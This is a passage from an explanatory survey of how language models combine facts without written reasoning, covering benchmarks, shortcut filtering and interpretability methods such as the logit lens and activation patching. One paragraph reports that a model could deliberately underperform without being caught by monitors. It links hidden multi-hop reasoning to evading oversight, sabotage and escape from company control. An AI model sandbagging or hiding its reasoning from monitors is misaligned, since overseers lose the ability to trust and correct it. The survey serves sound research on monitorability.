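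| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as adding filler. Neither method makes the model's reasoning visible, since neither adds any information about the answer to the text. A model's score for latent reasoning therefore depends on the prompt, and a test with a plain prompt may underrate what the model can do.

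Gemini 3 Pro's figures need extra care because Google offers no way to turn off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's answer, included 20 solved examples, and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. This unusual set-up may have lowered the score. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and the service returned only the answer, which would make the score too high.

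All these numbers are plain accuracies, like the 50% in the invented table. The post doesn't remove questions for which a model lacks one of the facts, so some of the errors probably come from gaps in knowledge. When Greenblatt used only facts that seemed especially well known, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%, and Greenblatt could only guess why.

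A related experiment comes closer to showing where the difficulty lies. In January 2023 Leo Gao, an AI researcher, set up a prediction market on whether a model would be able, by 2026 and without written steps, to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death. (The answer is 92 + 76 = 168.) Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got this right in all 128 attempts. Greenblatt then built many similar questions, in two versions:

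| Question | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts and give the number | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts and name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

In the easier version a model can look up both facts side by side and then add them. The harder version needs one more look-up, and the model can't start on it until it has the sum. These models surely know the elements by number, so the extra fact itself is easy. Having to use it last cost Opus 4.5 almost 80 points. (The two versions draw on slightly different facts, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.)

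This may also explain the collapse at four hops. Gemini 3 Pro kept a little over half its accuracy from two hops to three. If it had kept the same proportion from three to four, it would have scored about 19%, well above chance. It scored lower, which suggests a limit on how many look-ups the model can do in sequence before it must answer, and not just a risk of error that adds up with each hop. This inference is tentative because four-hop questions may also involve more obscure facts.

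### GPT-6 Astra

The limit rose in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to early reports, it solved competition mathematics problems that take people 30 minutes, without writing any steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems that take people two or three minutes, and that length had been doubling about once a year. Subramani, writing on LessWrong that month, suspected that Astra had already seen the problems during training, and made up new multi-hop questions to check.

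Subramani gave 24 prompts to Astra and to OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with an instruction not to reason and to begin the reply with the answer. Two prompts ran 50 times on each model and the rest ran 20 times, for 540 replies per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply.

Several of the questions form a series in which each one drops the first step of the one before it. The longest starts with the city where Einstein was born, then moves to the longest river through that city, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, the inventor that capital's airport is named after, and finally the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname.

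| Where the question starts | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

The step counts here include counting the letters. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

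Some chains don't get harder as they get longer. One question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to make sake. Astra was right every time and Sol never was. A longer version describes sake only as the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white, so the model must first identify Japan and then its national drink. Astra was still right every time, and Sol was right 5% of the time.

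These results are striking, but they're examples and not a benchmark, as Subramani acknowledges. Running one question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but not what share of such questions it could answer, and the ladder is one question in four lengths. Subramani also didn't report separate tests of each fact, so readers can't calculate latent composability from the results.

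A model could also get some answers right through shortcuts. Surnames mostly have between four and ten letters, so a model that understood only the last step could guess among about seven elements and be right perhaps one time in seven. Astra got 4 of 20 right (20%) on the longest version, which is about what such guessing would produce. A model could also skip the geography, because few airports are named after inventors. But if Astra had relied on this, it should have done about as well starting from Einstein's birth city as from Belgrade, and it did far worse. Its scores of 62% and 70% on the middle two versions are hard to explain without some chaining.

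Subramani thinks Astra was not writing hidden steps. The interface reported none, and the replies contained no steps. Astra also got the hardest questions wrong, and a model free to reason at length would probably get them right. It failed a short decoding puzzle every time. Subramani estimates that people who know the relevant facts would need less than two minutes to answer the questions Astra gets wrong.

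Subramani leans towards looping as the explanation. An ordinary transformer, the design behind nearly all these models, passes the text through a fixed stack of layers once for each token it produces. According to the technology site Sify, a looped transformer sends its internal results through the same layers again, and so computes for longer with the same parameters. This could matter a lot for multi-hop questions, because a model that finds the bridge entity late in the stack may already be past the layers that hold the next fact. A second pass gives it another chance to fetch that fact, and can carry over far more information than a single written word could. Subramani thinks this may help even if looping only doubles the depth of computation.

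Looping is a plausible mechanism, but there is little evidence for it so far. Astra is newer than Sol and probably differs in many other ways. Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence, and finds this unsatisfying because some specific mechanism must still fetch the extra facts. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who has written a detailed account of looped transformers, questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning, and Sify notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a connection. A cleaner test would train looped and ordinary models on the same invented facts, so that the models differed only in looping.

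OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol through its written reasoning. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught. The company thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the number of reasoning steps a model can take without writing them down affects which tasks carry most of the risk. Subramani guesses that simple deliberate underperformance takes zero to three hops, and that escaping from a company's control would take a great many.

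### When the facts are in the prompt

A tester can state the facts in the prompt so that the result doesn't depend on whether the model remembers them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with 64 base models trained from scratch at Meta. The models had between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, and each was trained on one or two trillion tokens.

The prompt gives three people's birth years. It then introduces three more people and, for each, names someone from the first group with the same birth year. The question is when one of the newcomers was born. For example:

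- Ann was born in 1987.
- Bob was born in the same year as Ann.
- Bob was born in the year of …

Ann is the bridge entity. The names and years are random, so no text from training can supply the answer. A model that picks one of the three years at random is right a third of the time.

Nearly every model stayed within five points of that third. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did noticeably better, at about 50%. By the guessing formula this corresponds to combining the facts on a quarter of the questions:

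k = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 25%

Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements removed most of even this advantage. The models could find the statements. In a separate test where the prompt directly gave five people's birth years and asked for one of them, every model was right at least 99.1% of the time when there was no unrelated text. Allen-Zhu also tried other kinds of facts, other wordings and models that mix two designs, but none made two-hop answers reliable.

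Small models can still struggle after further training. *Composition Collapse* gave Qwen2.5 7B Instruct questions about invented families, places and quantities, with all the facts in the prompt. It got every sub-question right in only 36 of 165 cases, and failed most of those 36 when it had to combine the answers. (The paper gives the failure rate as 88.9%, but its own breakdown adds up to 28 of 36, or 78%.)

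Much stronger models do not have this trouble. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of every year's Nobel laureate, and asked it to follow the chain without writing anything. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. Like the birth-year test, this is a matching exercise that needs no knowledge. Opus 4.5 has had much more training than Allen-Zhu's models. That training was of several kinds, and the comparison can't show which kind made the difference. Allen-Zhu expects that larger models trained on more text may learn the skill, and recommends mixing simple two-hop examples into the training text from early on.

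From the birth-year result, Allen-Zhu concludes that ordinary benchmarks probably involve almost no two-hop reasoning when used to compare small models. Yet Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters correctly names the capital for some of Khandelwal and Pavlick's parks and landmarks. It may have learned to combine facts, perhaps because Meta trained it on more text. But landmarks and capitals also often appear together in writing, an association that random names and years don't provide. On some tasks, Khandelwal and Pavlick found no sign of the intermediate fact inside the model when it answered correctly.

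## How a right answer can come from a shortcut

Latent composability counts every right answer as a success at combining facts, provided that the model knows both of them. For the question about Kurosawa's currency, the reasoning behind this is:

1. The model knows that Kurosawa was Japanese.
2. The model knows that Japan's currency is the yen.
3. The model answers "yen" to the question about the currency of Kurosawa's home country.
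4. Therefore, the model combined the two facts.

Statements 1 to 3 can all be true while 4 is false. They show that the model had both facts available, but it may have got the answer from another source, such as an article that gives the budget of *Seven Samurai* in yen. To conclude 4, we also need to assume that a model that hadn't combined the facts would probably have got the answer wrong.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on this premise:

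odds after the answer = odds before × P(right | combined) / P(right | not combined)

Suppose a tester starts with a 50% probability that a model combines the facts, and a model that combines them is always right. If a model that doesn't combine them would still be right 66% of the time, like the guesser who went by the sound of people's names, one right answer raises the probability of combining only to 60%. If it would be right 5% of the time, the probability rises to 95%. Checking whether the model knows each fact doesn't lower its chance of being right by other means, so testers have to deal with that separately.

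### Ways around the bridge entity

The head entity and the answer may have appeared together in the model's training text. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, checked this for 3,000 questions of two to four hops from MQuAKE, a question set built on Wikidata. They counted how often each pair occurred together in the English Wikipedia. More than two thirds of the pairs did so at least once, and some did so over 10,000 times:

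| Head entity | Answer | What the question asks for | Times together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island | English | Languages of the head of government there | 42,754 |
| Twitter | United States | Citizenship of Twitter's chief executive | 35,435 |
| Fanta | Atlanta | Headquarters of Fanta's maker | 25,834 |
| Jerry Rivers | Donald Trump | Head of state of Rivers's country | 0 |
| Nick Rimando | London | Capital of the country where Rimando's sport began | 0 |

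A high count shows only that a shortcut was available. Many of the paragraphs about Rhode Island may refer to English settlers rather than the language. A paragraph saying that the Coca-Cola Company of Atlanta makes Fanta contains both facts in the chain, so it could help a model learn the two hops as well as the shortcut.

Ju and colleagues also checked whether GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, treated the two groups of questions differently. They compared the parts of the network that mattered most for a multi-hop answer with those that mattered for the single facts. The overlap was 3.4% for pairs that occurred together ten times or fewer, and 2.9% for the rest. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence because the overlap is so small in both groups.

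Another possibility is that the model stored the combined fact whole. Ju and colleagues' example is the question of which continent will host the next Olympic Games. When Tokyo was the next host, the two-hop route ran from the Games to Japan and from Japan to Asia. But a model could also have learned a single triple from its training text:

(next Olympic Games, continent of the host country, Asia)

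A model that answers from this triple has stored the answer as a single fact, so it isn't guessing. The two routes give the same answer until the facts change. If the host becomes France, the two-hop route leads to Europe, but the stored triple still gives Asia.

A model can also skip the first fact and give a common answer for the last relation, such as "euro" for any currency question. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) looked inside several models for signs that they had recalled each fact in a chain. Mistral 7B answered over 44% of the questions correctly by a shortcut, and across the models most shortcuts used only the second fact. When the models saw worked examples and wrote out their steps, they solved over 90% of the questions by recalling both facts. The exact percentages may not mean much, because the method used to locate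 facts in a network is disputed.

Finally, a name can give away the bridge, as "Toyota Alphard" does, or at least suggest it, as "Akira Kurosawa" does.

A model can use more than one of these routes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches its answers. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, they found real two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts. Statement 4 can therefore be partly true of a single answer.

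### How big would a lookup table have to be?

We can judge how informative a question is by imagining a model that never combines facts and instead has a lookup table with one entry for every question it can answer. For five facts about each of 200 countries, such as the currency and the capital, the table needs 200 × 5 = 1,000 entries. Any good model has to store these single facts anyway.

If the questions are about the home countries of a million people, the table needs 1,000,000 × 5 = 5,000,000 entries. A model that combines facts stores only the million nationalities and the 1,000 country facts, about a fifth as much.

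This is a modest saving, and the table would easily fit into a modern model. With about 200 possible answers, each entry takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits per parameter, the whole table takes 19 million parameters, about 2% of a one-billion-parameter model.

The table grows much faster when each hop has several relations to choose from. Suppose that five relations, such as mother, spouse and teacher, link each of the million people to others in the group. The number of questions with k hops is then 1,000,000 × 5^k, but the number of single facts stays the same:

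| Questions | Table entries | Single facts needed | Parameters for the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five facts about 200 countries | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| The same facts about a million people's countries | 5 million | 1 million | 19 million |
| Two hops between a million people | 25 million | 5 million | 250 million |
| Six hops between a million people | 15.6 billion | 5 million | 156 billion |

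The last row is the only one where size alone makes a complete table implausible for most models. Levesque (2009), in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, used a more extreme case to answer the philosopher John Searle's argument about someone who produces fluent Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Levesque imagined someone who can't add but looks up the total of twenty ten-digit numbers in a book. A book that listed every sum would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A book that could actually exist would have to contain a method for adding, and anyone who learned it by heart would know how to add. Right answers to such sums are therefore evidence of how the person produces them, but right answers about countries and currencies aren't, because a complete table of those is tiny.

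For two-hop questions, the text people write gives a better limit on how many answers a model could have memorized. A model can memorize a direct link between a minor footballer and the anthem of the player's home country only if some text connected the two, and probably none did. The most informative questions therefore draw on a very large set of head entities, combine relations that people seldom mention together, and have many possible answers. Questions about one country's neighbour or a famous director's currency have none of these advantages.

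Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, used the same idea to work out what small models were doing. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, linked them at random through 17 relations, and trained models from scratch on questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" For N people and R relations, the storage needed is:

- N × R² × log₂ N bits to memorise the answer to every two-hop question
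- N × R × log₂ N bits to store each single fact once
- twice that amount to store each single fact in two places

For 1,000 people and 17 relations, memorizing the answer to every two-hop question takes about 2.9 million bits. Storing the single-hop facts takes about 170,000 bits, or 340,000 with a second copy in later layers. The second copy would help a model that finds the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop) too late to use the first copy.

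The models' capacity fitted the two-copy account best. They could also answer some two-hop questions that Johnston and colleagues had left out of the training data, which a lookup table could not do. When models wrote out the bridge entity first, their capacity suggested that they stored each fact only once. But under some conditions, very small models got stuck memorising answers one by one even after they ran out of room, although combining facts would have given better results.

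### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built the SOCRATES dataset in 2024 to provide two-hop questions that a model could hardly answer without combining facts. Other two-hop questions allow a shortcut, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but Johansson is American and appears alongside the United States in many documents, so a model could guess the answer from that association without working out the year.

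They built the dataset in five steps:

1. **Pair the facts.** They took pairs of Wikidata facts that share a bridge entity.
2. **Exclude relations.** They left out combinations of relations that tend to make the answer obvious or link it closely to the head entity.
3. **Search training text.** They searched about 4.8 billion documents of the kind that developers use for pretraining. If the head entity and the answer appeared in the same document, they dropped the question.
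4. **Search the web.** They used a search engine to look for pairs that the collections had missed.
5. **Remove guessable questions.** They removed cases that a model might get right by guessing, or because part of the answer matched part of the question.

This left 7,232 cases, on which they measured the latent composability of 41 models.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models reached about 80% when it was a country, but only 5% or 6% when it was a year. The models did far better when they could write out their steps, so they probably understood the questions and knew the facts. The difficulty seems to have been using one fact to find the next without writing anything down.

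Yang and colleagues also applied their checks to an earlier dataset and found that 85% of it was open to shortcuts. A model could therefore have scored well on that dataset without combining any facts, though, as with the counts from Wikipedia, the figure doesn't measure how often models actually took a shortcut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* concludes that memorised answers can explain most, but not all, of models' success on real-world two-hop questions when they answer without written steps.

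### Why countries did so well

The 80% figure is weak evidence that models are good at questions like the one about Kurosawa's currency. Only 166 of the 7,232 cases, about 2%, have a country as the bridge, and their answers are anthems, country codes and founding years, never currencies.

A score of 80% on 166 questions has a margin of error of about six points, or more if a model knew both facts for only some of them. The questions involve at most a few hundred different second facts, so some may share one. The 80% is also the score of the best models out of 41, so some of it may be luck. These uncertainties are too small to bring the country score near 5%, so the gap between countries and years is real.

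Yang and colleagues' explanation is that models more often formed an internal representation of the bridge entity on the types of question that the models answered well. This is useful evidence that they were using the bridge, but it doesn't explain why a model would represent a country more readily than a year.

There are several possible reasons:

- **Guessing the bridge.** There are about 200 countries, and the name of a person or institution often suggests which one is relevant. The filter checks the head entity against the answer and not against the bridge, so it leaves these clues in place. Names say almost nothing about years.
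- **More practice.** Texts constantly use someone's country without naming it, for example when they mention a national team or a language. Predicting such text may teach a model to work out the country early, before it knows what the question will ask.
- **Extra copies.** If a model needs a second copy of a fact in its later layers, as Johnston and colleagues suggest, it is more likely to have one for the Japanese anthem than for an event in a particular year.
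- **Loose association.** A Japanese university is closely associated with many Japanese things. A model might pick out the anthem from that cluster without ever settling on Japan, even if no document mentions both the university and the anthem.

The first and last of these would mean that the 80% comes partly from a shortcut. The other two are ways of learning to combine facts, and would mean that the models really are better with countries. The published scores aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply. A tester could begin to find out by using only head entities whose names reveal nothing about their country.

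The weak result on questions whose bridge is a year also came from models of that time. Gemini 3 Pro's 60% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, whose bridges are numbers, shows that later models can use a number they haven't written down.

### What the filter misses

The search covered public collections of text. Developers don't publish everything they train on, so some pairs that the filter counted as unseen may appear in private or machine-written training text. A search for names also misses nicknames, other spellings and other languages. A Japanese article might discuss Kurosawa and the yen without writing either in English.

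The filter can't rule out indirect associations either. Kurosawa appears in documents with the film company Toho, and Toho appears in others with sums in yen. A model trained on both sets of documents could link Kurosawa with the yen even if no document mentions the two together.

Some newer tests use the graph as the filter, which takes much less work than searching billions of documents. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) randomly generates chains of one to six hops from 30 single-valued Wikidata relations between popular entities. It removes a chain if Wikidata directly links two non-adjacent entities in it, or if one entity's name appears in an earlier one's. The name rule would catch the Toyota Alphard, whose name contains its maker's. But the Kurosawa question would pass, because Wikidata has no direct link between Kurosawa and the yen, however often people write about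 them together.

Detkov and colleagues tested three recent open models (from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families) on chains of facts, using only chains in which the model knew each fact. The models had to answer from memory without written steps. They got between 37% and 64% of the two-hop questions right, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. The lower accuracy on longer chains may reflect a limit on reasoning, but shortcuts would produce a similar pattern, since an entity is usually less closely associated with something four steps away than with something two steps away.

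### When the filter removes too much

A strict filter also throws out good questions. Suppose that a person appears in m documents, and that the answer appears in a share q of all documents. Even if the two have nothing to do with each other, the chance that they never appear in the same document is about

(1 − q)^m ≈ e^(−mq)

If an answer appears in one document in 1,000, the chance that it appears in none of a person's documents is about 90% for a person mentioned in 100 documents and less than 1% for a person mentioned in 5,000. The filter therefore removes nearly all questions about famous people, including those whose answer is not stated in any text, and keeps questions about obscure people. This may be why so few questions with a country as the bridge remained. Currency questions would be especially likely to be removed, because words like "dollar" and "euro" appear in so many documents.

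The remaining questions can be odd ones that hardly anyone would need to answer. Greenblatt used a different method, choosing facts with little connection to each other, and one resulting question is who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. (The answer is Roger Martin du Gard, in 1937.) In the comments on *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a reader asked what real danger such questions correspond to, since a model planning sabotage would probably have seen the relevant facts together in training. Greenblatt agreed that the information needed for sabotage would be much more closely associated than unrelated hops are, but still thinks the questions are worth asking because they may reveal a general weakness in what current models can do without writing out their reasoning.

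Low scores on odd questions may therefore underestimate how well a model handles related facts, the ones it mostly needs. But the more closely the facts are related, the harder it is to tell whether the model combined them. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the currency of Kurosawa's country, but it does to someone who has just told the model that the Olympics have moved to France, because a model that relies on a shortcut may answer as if they hadn't.

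## Whether the intermediate fact appears inside the model

Researchers can also look for shortcuts by examining what a model computes before it answers. If a model completes "The currency of the country of citizenship of Akira Kurosawa is" by combining two facts, some trace of Japan should appear inside it before the yen does. If it has learned to link Kurosawa directly to the yen, Japan may not appear at all.

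A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B, 80 in Llama 3 70B). Each layer computes an update from the lists and adds it to them. Its attention heads move information from one token to later ones, and its MLP, a small neural network, works on each token separately and seems to store many of the model's facts. Researchers call the running list at each token the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's list by a fixed table to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next.

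Layers pass information to each other only through the residual stream, so a model that works in steps has to leave its intermediate results there. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a post on LessWrong, makes this argument for arithmetic. The natural way to compute (3 + 4) × 2 requires representing seven, although seven appears in neither the question nor the answer. Even so, someone looking at the values in the residual stream might not be able to recognise the seven.

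### Reading a state and replacing it

The simplest way to read the residual stream is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to a middle layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

h is the list of numbers at one token, norm rescales it, W_U is the table that produces the scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, the result is the token the model would produce if the later layers added nothing. For the Kurosawa prompt, a researcher would look for "Japan" near the top in the middle layers and "yen" at the end. The lens often gives nonsense in early layers because they represent things differently from late ones.

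Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that decodes a model's hidden state by having the model generate text from it. They gave the model a second prompt that briefly describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with an "x", and replaced the hidden state at the "x" with the one they wanted to read. If the model then generated a description of John Lennon, the state probably encoded Lennon.

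Neither method shows whether the model uses the information the researcher reads from its internal states. To test this, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, copy an internal state from one run into the other, run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer changes.

### Two tests on LLaMA 2

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both hops in Meta's LLaMA 2, a family of models from 2023. (The same researchers went on to build SOCRATES.) They wrote 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata facts. One is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. They ran two tests on each prompt:

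- **Recall.** They changed the song to one by someone else, such as "Thriller", and used the logit lens to check whether "Stevie" scored higher with the original song. A model that ignored the song would pass half the time.
- **Use.** They nudged the internal state in the direction that raised the score of "Stevie" fastest. They then checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is again half.

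At the best layer, the smallest model (7 billion parameters) passed the recall test on 71% of prompts and the largest (70 billion) on 78%. Size didn't help with the use test, where the smallest scored 64% and the largest 61%. The smallest model passed both tests on 46% of prompts. That share fell to 38% when the researchers changed the relation instead of the song, for example from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". They put the overall rate of passing both tests at about 40%, against 25% for chance.

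The combined result is weaker than it looks. If the two tests were independent, the smallest model would pass both on 0.71 × 0.64 = 45% of prompts, almost exactly the observed rate. So each step happened more often than chance, but there is little sign that the two tended to happen on the same prompts. The tests also count any increase, however small, and include prompts that the model answered wrongly. However, Yang and colleagues examined one layer at a time, so they may have missed reasoning spread over several.

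The average covers question types with very different results, and the models again did well on questions about countries. One type asks for the president of a country that the prompt identifies only by its anthem. Models of all three sizes passed the use test on 82% to 89% of these prompts. Another type asks for the anthem of an unnamed country, and the models passed both tests on 66% to 82% of those prompts.

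### The second fact may come too late

Biran and colleagues studied six models from the LLaMA 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they looked for the bridge entity, John Lennon, at the head entity, "Imagine", and for the answer, Yoko Ono, at the final "is". They could read the bridge entity at the end of the head entity in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The answer appeared in later layers. On questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity became readable around layer 8 of 40 on average, and the answer around layer 17.

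They concluded that the model does the two look-ups in different parts of the stack. For the Kurosawa question, the work would go like this:

| Part of the stack | At "Kurosawa" | At the final "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Look up Kurosawa's nationality and find Japan | Nothing to look up yet |
| Middle layers | Pass Japan on | Receive Japan |
| Late layers | | Look up Japan's currency and find the yen |

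This arrangement can explain why a model fails a two-hop question although it can recall each fact separately. If only the early layers hold the fact that Japan uses the yen, the model can still complete "The currency of Japan is", because those layers receive "Japan" as input. In the two-hop question, information about Japan reaches the final word only after the early layers have run, and an ordinary transformer can't run them again. A second copy of the fact in later layers, like the one Johnston and colleagues inferred in small models, would solve the problem.

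Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with a method they call back-patching. They took a state from a later layer, fed it into an earlier layer at the same token, and let the model continue from there, so that the state went through the earlier layers again. Among questions that the models had failed even though they could recall each fact separately, some choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66%, depending on the model and the token.

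That is the share back-patching could repair if someone already knew which layers to use. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and success with any one pair counted as a repair, so some repairs may be due to chance. Biran and colleagues don't offer back-patching as a practical method, and they expect that having the model write out its steps would work far better.

Their other measurements fit the explanation only partly. In four of the six models, the bridge entity became readable later on failed questions than on correct ones. The largest difference was in Llama 3 8B, where it appeared at layer 11.9 on average instead of 8.9. In the other two models it appeared slightly earlier on failed questions. At the final word, three of the four Llama models showed the answer a little before the bridge entity on average, which is the wrong order for two look-ups in sequence.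 (The averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't prove that the order was wrong in any single one.)

Recalling even one fact can take many of a model's layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) tracked how the predictions of Pythia 6.9B changed across its 32 layers as it recalled facts. When the answer was three tokens long, its first token became the top prediction only around layer 27 on average. A model that needed that many layers to find the bridge entity would have few left for a second look-up.

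Models that read images can run into a similar problem, because they have to recognise what a picture shows before they can recall facts about it. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found that language models use their early MLPs to help recall facts about a named entity. Three LLaVA models built on such language models failed to use their early MLPs this way when the entity was shown in a picture. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B succeeded, so models that read images don't necessarily have this weakness.

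A rival explanation for the failures is that a model may represent Japan differently when it produces "Japan" as an answer than when it reads "Japan" in a question. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves for a simplified transformer that two-hop reasoning doesn't emerge unless the training data also includes examples that map the bridge entity to itself. Adding layers wouldn't solve this problem. The mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation for large models, because back-patching worked in many cases, which requires early layers to be able to use states from later ones.

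The bridge entity may also appear before the answer only in short chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Patchscopes in *Layer-Order Inversion* to study GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions of two to four hops. On two-hop questions they found the expected order. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last word around layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge entity became readable at the head entity (layer 5.6). They suggest that the model recalls many related things at once from the wording of the question, and that later layers pick out the answer.

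A shortcut would produce the same pattern. In many MQuAKE questions, such as the one that leads from Twitter to the United States, the head entity and the answer often occur together, so a model could recall the answer early without following the chain. Liu and colleagues call it a shortcut when the model relies directly on this early recall. When they corrupted the early layers at the last few words, the right answer became less likely, and the effect was stronger in GPT-J, the weaker model. Some of their samples are small, with only 42 four-hop questions for which GPT-J knew every fact and answered correctly.

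### Answers without a visible bridge

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the bridge can be clearly readable inside a model on one task and not at all on another. They applied the logit lens to every layer of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, using only examples where the model answered each hop and the combined question correctly. When the task is to find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite appears first and the Spanish word then replaces it. The director never becomes readable when the model has to go from a film to its director's birth year.

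Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how highly the intermediate result ranked in each layer. In 82% of examples, it either ranked first or second in at least one layer or stayed outside the top ten in every layer. They describe the model as having two mechanisms, one compositional and one direct.

The model was not much more accurate on tasks where an intermediate result was visible. The correlation was weak (r² = 0.22), so the model seems able to reach right answers with or without one. The geometry of the model's embeddings was a much better predictor of whether an intermediate result appeared. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model, and the output table holds a similar list for each token the model can produce. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick used 100 examples to fit a single shift from the input's list to the answer's list, much as TransE represents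 a relation as a shift. They then measured how close this shift came to the right answers on the remaining examples. The better the shift worked, the less often an intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65). The model apparently doesn't need an intermediate step when it can get from the question to the answer in one.

Only 12 of the 18 tasks had enough correct examples, so each correlation rests on 12 points. With so few, an r² of 0.65 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9, and an r² of 0.22 with one from 0 to about 0.7. The link with geometry is more secure than its range suggests, because the researchers found it in every other model they tested, with an average r² of 0.66. But a link between visible steps and accuracy could be much stronger than the r² of 0.22 suggests.

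### Swapping the bridge entity

The best evidence that a model uses a bridge entity comes from replacing that entity inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They approximated the model with a second network made of 30 million features, most of which are easier to interpret than the model's own neurons. In this network, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

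They then suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated the California ones, which they had found using a version of the sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The Dallas case shows that a model can reason this way, even if it also uses a shortcut. How often this happens is unclear from this case, because the method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and they published the successes.

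*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes a larger experiment on Google's Gemma 2 27B. The prompts are lists of pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris. Oshawa," and the model has to complete the list with "Ottawa". The prompt doesn't mention any country. Other prompts pair universities with telephone calling codes. The researchers copied the output of one pair of attention heads from a calling-code prompt into a capital-city prompt.

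The swap moved the model's answer towards the capital of the university's country. If those heads had carried the finished answer, it would have moved towards a calling code instead. The capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands before the swap, but in one set of these swaps it reached the top ten at least 73% of the time and came first more than 40% of the time. The heads must therefore have carried something like the country itself, in a form the model could use for different questions. Gemma 2 2B, which was much less accurate, had only a weak and noisy version of this mechanism.

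The most systematic swaps come from Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the company published in July 2026. It introduces the Jacobian lens, a correction to the logit lens for the differences between layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J · h))

Each layer has a matrix J that records how a small change to a state at that layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. If J is the identity matrix, the formula is the logit lens. The lens that uses J also gives a direction in the residual stream for each word in the vocabulary, so researchers can remove the "France" component from a state and add the same amount of "China".

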